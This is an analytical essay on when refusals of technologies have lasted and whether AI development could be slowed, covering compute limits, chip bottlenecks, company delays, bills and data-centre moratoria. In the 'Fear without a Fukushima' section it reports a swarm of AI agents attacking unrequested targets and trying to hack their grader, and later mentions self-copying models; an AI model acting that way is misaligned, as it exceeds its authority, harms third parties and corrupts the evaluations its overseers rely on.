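Several writers have compared refusals directly, but mostly with thin evidence. Maas has the longest list of refusals, which he gathered from published histories and which still needs a good deal of checking. His Verfassungsblog essay picks out features that seem to have helped a country or institution hold back alone: a long and uncertain route to the finished technology with nothing profitable on the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. The list includes Project West Ford, an American scheme to bounce radio signals off copper needles in orbit. The Americans put the needles up in 1963 and dropped the idea for ordinary reasons of efficiency, because communications satellites were better.

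Korzekwa worked from three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials, and warns that he wrote more confidently than he believes. AI Impacts lists eleven other kinds of case as plausible but has not investigated them. Korzekwa's main lesson is that social disapproval can stop a valuable technology, especially when it backs up rules that someone enforces. For example, a company that broke the safety rules to build a reactor would lose far more than the fine. Such norms are mostly local, as the difference between France and Italy on nuclear power shows, but scientists can spread them across borders.

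Charlie Harrison, who credited protesters with much of Europe's moratorium on modified crops, compared six technologies by estimating how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of a refusal or a stricter policy. His highest estimates are 40 to 70 points for Britain's tougher climate targets in 2019 and 30 to 60 for the end of Harvard's geoengineering flight. He estimates 20 to 40 points for President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control and 10 to 30 for the German phase-out. His lowest estimates are 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons and 1 to 10 for the tighter international rules of 1990 on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer.

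These numbers are guesses. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, and he writes that Italy never had nuclear power, although it ran reactors until the late 1980s. He also discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. The ranking is more useful than the figures, because it suggests that protest achieves more against a university experiment than against a weapons programme.

All three writers chose cases in which somebody held back. Finding that most refusals followed a frightening accident would mean little unless accidents were rarer among the technologies that people kept using. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, avoid this problem by reviewing both successful and failed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the treaties on land mines and cluster bombs. They concluded that states weigh a weapon's usefulness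 against how horrible it seems, and that usefulness counts most. An agreement's success then depends on how clear it is, whether states can obey it in practice, whether they can check on each other, and how many must agree. Legal status made little difference. But Scharre and Lamberth already knew what had happened to each weapon when they judged how useful it was.

### Six conditions

These comparisons and the histories of particular refusals suggest six conditions that help a refusal last. These are hypotheses, because with so few cases, six conditions can be made to fit almost anything. To test them properly, researchers would list technologies that somebody wanted to stop, score each one on the conditions without knowing whether it was stopped, and then compare the scores with the outcomes.

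Low competitive pressure, or protection from it, comes first because it follows directly from Dafoe's mechanism. The Amish fit because the American state defends them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines also fits, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined it when they felt fairly safe and left after Russia invaded Ukraine. Poison gas in the Second World War doesn't fit. The main powers in Europe did not use it against each other's armies, despite intense competitive pressure. According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear that the enemy will reply in kind restrains armies in wartime. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who could not respond with gas. Rivalry can therefore support a refusal, provided that each side can hurt the other in the same way.

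*A substitute* makes refusing easier and can win over the industry. By the late 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, expected to profit from selling replacements, and it supported the treaty that restricted CFCs. Armies accepted a ban on permanently blinding lasers partly because they could keep lasers that dazzle for a moment. The Amish refusal of television is the exception, because for decades they had nothing equivalent. A substitute should count only if it was available when people refused, because otherwise the reasoning would be circular.

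Refusals are also more likely to last when few parties have to agree, or when one authority can block the technology at a bottleneck. Each extra party may cheat or hold out. A single government can stop a reactor by refusing it a site or a licence, whereas Brazil could not watch every farmer with smuggled soya. Scharre and Lamberth note that the American and Soviet governments managed very complicated arms treaties, partly because only two parties had to agree. But having few parties is not much use if they cannot see what the others are doing. The same two governments mattered most to the ban on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start.

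It matters that violations are easy to see, because people who hold back want to know that others are holding back too. When an aircraft breaks the ban on sonic booms, everybody under its path can hear it. The naval treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but Scharre and Lamberth suggest that battleships were too big to hide. They also find that a complete ban usually holds better than a rule about how to use something, because any use violates a complete ban. Attempts to limit submarines and bombers to certain targets collapsed in wartime. On a small scale, the Amish ban on owning cars has likewise held better than their rule about where a telephone may be kept.

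The American refusal of biological weapons is an exception to this condition, since it lasted even though neither side could check on the other. The Americans had their own reasons for giving up the weapons, and those reasons did not depend on Soviet restraint. Visibility is probably essential only when each side holds back because the other does.

People refuse more readily when *the harm is concrete and they fear it*. After the Fukushima accident, a German government that had just extended the lives of its reactors turned against nuclear power. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power and of deliberate infection still cite Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, but he can't tell whether those events changed people's minds or just gave existing opponents good arguments. Modified crops don't fit this pattern well, because Europeans turned against them without any such accident. Fear alone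 is not enough. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible than chemical ones, because they are so much more useful.

The last condition is an early decision. Refusing early should be easier, because once a company has built factories and trained staff, thousands of people stand to lose from a refusal. Dafoe advises asking at the start of a big investment whether it will make other paths harder to take. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner when Boeing had built only a mock-up. But Austria refused a power station that was already finished, and Germany closed 17 working reactors.

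Deciding early also has a drawback that the other conditions don't, because nobody knows yet what to forbid. In 1899 several governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead and let the wind carry it. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that early bans describe what a weapon is for and leave out technical details. Deciding early is the weakest of the six conditions, since many early refusals look successful mainly because no one has been able to break them yet.

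### Starting and lasting

Refusals start mainly because of fear and timing. Merkel's reversal, after an accident and just before an election, is the clearest example. In a small field, a few respected people can also be enough to start one, as Paul Berg and his colleagues were in 1974. Almost all of Harrison's estimates concern how refusals like these start, and they are a poor guide to what happens afterward. He gives protest much of the credit for ending Harvard's experiment, but other groups have since raised far more money for similar work.

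Whether a refusal lasts depends more on what people must give up to maintain it than on how worried they are. Belgium and Sweden had argued about reactor safety for decades, but their need for energy changed their governments' minds. Low competitive pressure and good substitutes therefore matter more as time passes. Either can disappear, which may make a refusal harder to maintain even if people are as worried as ever.

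The rules for changing a decision matter too, and the published comparisons hardly discuss them. Germany's first phase-out was an ordinary law, and eight years later a new majority weakened it with another. Austria put its ban into the constitution, so removing it takes two thirds of parliament. In Taiwan, supporters of a restart won the vote but fell short of the required share of the electorate. An Amish church that can't agree about a device usually keeps the old rule. In the last three cases, disagreement leaves the existing decision in place, so getting a refusal adopted may be the hardest part.

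But procedure can't prevent a reversal indefinitely when the pressure for one is strong. The Baltic states left the mine treaty lawfully, with large parliamentary majorities. A refusal is more secure when the means of reversing it are also gone, as in Germany, which is dismantling its reactors. Switzerland forbids new reactors but still runs old ones, so it has kept the engineers, regulators and sites, and could reverse its decision much more easily.

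## Does AI meet the conditions under which refusals have held?

AI meets some of the six conditions well but fails the most important one. A few companies lead the field, and they depend on scarce chips in very large data centers. But they are racing each other and China for what they expect to be very large gains, and refusals seldom last under that kind of pressure. How much this matters depends on what people want to refuse, because proposals range from a rule about a single use to a ban on a whole line of research.

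### Four possible refusals

A government can forbid a particular use of AI. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the example of barring AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it. Companies would still improve the technology and sell it for other purposes.

A town or country can refuse new data centres, the buildings where companies develop and run AI. The usual reasons are local, such as electricity prices and water, so opponents often have nothing against AI itself.

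A limit on training would go further. Training is a calculation that can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and it produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so most proposals limit the amount of computation used in training instead.

The most ambitious refusal would be to not build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly everything. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban is formally a delay, but it could last indefinitely.

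### The pressure to keep up

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This is the mechanism Dafoe describes, reported by people who work under it. They asked the American government to help develop the means to slow the whole field together, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

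Far more money is at stake than in any earlier refusal. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. Five American companies have committed more than $3 trillion to AI, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). German utilities settled for €2.4 billion when they lost their reactors, so AI investors would have much more reason to fight a refusal.

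Erdil and Besiroglu, who later founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett, compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2023. They thought AI that could replace most workers might make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If one country grew at that rate and a rival of equal size grew at 3 per cent, the first economy would be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. No large economy has sustained growth close to that rate, but governments may act on the expectation of it.

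Rivalry between countries is harder to restrain than rivalry between companies, because countries have no government above them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others catch up by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Both practices make it hard to keep an existing ability from a rival. But followers who copy also depend on the leader, so an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies somewhat too, though nobody knows by how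 much. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### What the refusers could keep

The models most customers already use would be a good substitute for a more powerful one. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) describes a limit on training that would let people keep running existing AI. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) A hospital or a software firm would lose only future improvements, a much smaller sacrifice than an Amish family makes by doing without a car.

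Investors and armies are harder to satisfy with existing models. Companies have borrowed and built on the assumption that models will keep improving, and last year's model is no substitute for the one a rival is about to finish. Peter Barnett also expects restraint to cost more as more of the economy depends on AI.

### Few chip makers, many copies

Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the one that calls for a small number of parties. A few factories make virtually all the most advanced chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are easy to find. China is short of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of the country's largest AI data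 centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

This bottleneck may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 of today's chips to train, a factor of 3 a year would reduce that to 100 chips in a little over six years, which leaves time to negotiate a treaty. A factor of 60 would do so in less than two years, which is hardly enough time.

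In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that a long ban would dramatically slow these improvements, because money and talented people would move to other industries. That seems likely for companies, but less so for a government secretly trying to get ahead. Peter Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would have to cover some research as well as training.

The bottleneck also applies mainly to training. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government that tried to suppress such a model after its release would face the problem Brazil had with smuggled soya, but with copies that can be made in minutes rather than the season it takes to multiply seed.

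### Fear without a Fukushima

Public alarm grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In the worst known incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He has a commercial interest in people thinking AI is powerful, though here he was using the danger to argue for slowing down.

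The alarm reached Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group of organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards.

So far people mostly fear what AI might do later, whereas Germans had watched reactor buildings explode on television before their government gave up nuclear power. A refusal of AI may not require an accident, since the European campaign against modified crops succeeded without one. But European shoppers gained almost nothing from those crops, while many people now use AI every day.

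### How governments could lose the choice

The last of the six conditions is an early decision, and Peter Barnett's paper is mostly about timing. He asks whether governments would still be able to stop AI, and leaves open whether they should. Under his scheme, states would ban training above a set amount of computation, gather all but small groups of chips into monitored data centres, and inspect one another's centres. He identifies 15 developments that could make the scheme impossible or far more costly.

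| Kind of development | Examples | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Smuggled chips, chip-making in more countries, cheating on monitoring | Difficult, except for the cheating |
| Limits on computation stop working | Better training methods, new kinds of AI, training spread over many small sites | Almost impossible for new methods, difficult for the rest |
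| Somebody makes a catastrophically dangerous model | Training it, releasing it, or releasing one that can survive without people | Almost impossible |
| Restraint becomes politically harder | Dependence on AI, a more divided world, company lobbying, refusal of inspections | Difficult for the first two, easier for the rest |

The third row matters most, because no one knows how to prove that a model is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not convince a rival that it had. For a model able to copy itself from server to server, Peter Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, though even those measures might fail.

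His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad enough to include any model that could substantially help someone build a more dangerous one. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. If that is right, the companies may already have models that fit the definition, and part of the choice may already be gone. Peter Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. His argument is reasonable, but it would have supported acting at once in any year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on keeping the choice open.

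He recommends five measures, none of which would stop AI now. Governments should find out where existing chips are and require new ones to work only if they report their location. They should keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. They should pay for research on how to tell from outside whether chips are training a model or only running one. They should make companies report what their models can do, and protect employees who speak up. Finally, the United States and China should begin exchanging information, such as the locations of their large data centres.

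The second and the last of these measures conflict. Export controls keep the supply of chips concentrated, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips and to suspect that the United States talks about safety to stay ahead.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons

That suspicion has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to give an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the plan's failure is among the most common lessons. Several of the researchers also draw a more hopeful lesson from the same years, that a shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable.

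The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. They see no such shared interest between the United States and China on AI yet. Hendrycks and colleagues think one could develop, because each country could sabotage the other's data centres if its rival came too close to superintelligence. Fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas in the Second World War in a similar way. The threat of sabotage would work only if each side could tell how close the other was to superintelligence.

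Researchers disagree about secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues not to publish their work on fission. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, concluded that he had limited success at best, though he probably helped prepare the way for later censorship. Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and inferred that an AI company could not count on a long lead in which to make its system safe. Zaidi and Dafoe went further and argued that secrecy does harm by damaging the trust that an agreement needs.

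They also disagree about inspection. The most popular model for an AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But most of the works that discuss it stress its weaknesses and point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic. He thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to one that arms control has already handled if they monitor chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. Like uranium, chips are physical, scarce and hard to make, but they give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. A finished AI model can also be released for anyone to download, which has no nuclear equivalent.

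Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it also helps to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, but she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the 43 works were unlikely to include any by writers who think the comparison is worthless.

### Anthropic's delay

The clearest attempt at restraint by a company came in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its makers intend, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas,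 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work and that customers keep their current models.

The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods.

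Anthropic's other promise may do more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the field, the company will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, because the wait recurs with each new model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and had hoped to gain a year or two, but a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. All these numbers come from one forecasting model of something that has never happened, so they are better for comparing measures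 than for predicting dates.

Investors did not seem worried by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon and said Amodei was offering to slow to 85 km/h.

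By Amodei's account, this delay is not a refusal, since he calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The closest precedent is the biologists' pause of 1974. Those scientists also meant to resume their work, but every laboratory stopped, whereas Anthropic acted alone. The delay still counts slightly against automatism, because Anthropic gave up six weeks in a race whose leaders, it says, are a few months apart.

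### Governments, courts and towns

The White House has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms: press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

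Congress has debated the frontier AI bills at length but passed none of them. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards.

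The bills show how quickly opinion has moved. The original FRONTIER Act of July aimed to set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A licensing system could also grow stricter over time, as American reactor rules did, and stop a technology that nobody voted to ban. However, American utilities could build gas plants instead of reactors, while AI companies have no comparable business to turn to.

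On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. There appears to be no ruling yet. A Philippine court stopped Golden Rice by revoking a permit, but AI companies need no permit to train a model.

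Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November that countries agree on a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will pursue the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks, but has no text yet. If it ends as a statement of principles, it will be much like the UN's declaration on human cloning, which was not binding.

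Local opposition to data centres has stopped more construction than any of these. Data Center Watch, a firm that tracks the protests, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium, and some counties have done the same. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and began again in 2022 under stricter conditions. Dublin's grid operator stopped connecting new ones for several years, until the Irish regulator set terms for them in December 2025.

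These moratoria are mostly delays, and builders can go elsewhere. The International Energy Agency still expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. Local refusals could slow AI only if enough places with spare electricity also refused.

### Can AI be slowed, and should it be?

Grace made the best-known case for trying to slow AI down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She objected that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea too quickly, as if it required a world government, when many smaller steps would help. She also disputed the usual picture of an arms race, arguing that winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. Two governments that both believed this would have no reason to race, and would need only assurance that the other had stopped. But a government that thinks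 the danger is small will still want to win, and so will one that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

Heninger expects a less dramatic outcome than a race or a world government. He points out that someone told in 1978 that America would start almost no new reactors for decades might have predicted a war or a police state, but all that happened was regulation. Most innovation comes from a few cities, he argues, and when regulation crushes one of these clusters, it does not usually reappear abroad. He concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely and that finished software travels easily, but argues that governments can prosecute people based on where they live and that officials cannot distinguish AI companies' promises from any other industry's hype. That last point was much stronger in 2023 than it is now, because officials can now see the companies' revenue.

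Matthew Barnett, whom Heninger quotes, thinks that an indefinite pause would eventually require a worldwide police state, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines as computers and methods improve. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the human brain shows how little energy and data intelligence needs in principle, so there may be no natural limit to how far inspections would have to expand. Heninger replies that most known pauses have lasted about 50 years, which is weak evidence about whether one could last 1,000, but that no institution lasts that long by force, and any that does has to persuade each new generation.

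People who think restraint is futile usually cite competition with China. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can extend that lead by controlling chips, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries would have to reach an agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that the offer was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed.

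Others think that slowing down would be wrong even if it were possible. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but he put the chance that humanity dies out or seriously declines within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent. He still thought that short pauses could help a great deal. Heninger thinks the second figure is far too high. He notes that Ord, who takes such dangers seriously, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30.

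This disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Since there are about 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent should want the delay if they expect a year of safety research to reduce that risk even slightly. If they think the year would be wasted, they should not want the delay, however large the risk. Amodei changed his mind on this point. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control stronger ones.

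### The nearest precedents

A rule about particular uses of AI is most like the Amish rule about telephones, which lets people keep the tool but limits where it can do harm. That rule loosened over a century even among neighbours who could see one another's telephones. It would be much harder for a court to tell whether a lawyer had used AI to write a brief.

A town that refuses a data centre can still use AI, much as Italians went on using nuclear electricity from France after Italy refused reactors. But imported electricity needs a power line from a nearby country, whereas AI can run on another continent without users noticing a difference. Refusing a data centre therefore deprives the town of little and hardly restrains AI.

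A limit on AI training most resembles the naval treaty of 1922, in which a few rival powers capped the size and number of their battleships. Large data centres are hard to hide, as battleships were. But a cap on computing power would weaken faster than the treaty's cap on tonnage, because each year an equally capable model can be trained with about a third of the computing power, and battleships never improved that quickly. The treaty also lasted only until the 1930s, when Japan withdrew because it no longer accepted a smaller navy than its rivals'.

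Refusing to build superintelligence is most like the biologists' decision not to make mirror bacteria. In both cases, some of the people best able to build the thing have warned that it might kill nearly everyone, and nobody has built it yet. Both groups also want to continue with related work that could bring the danger closer. But hardly anyone had a use for a mirror bacterium, and the few scientists working towards one could turn to other research. Several of the world's most valuable companies are trying to build superintelligence, and their investors have already paid for much of the attempt.
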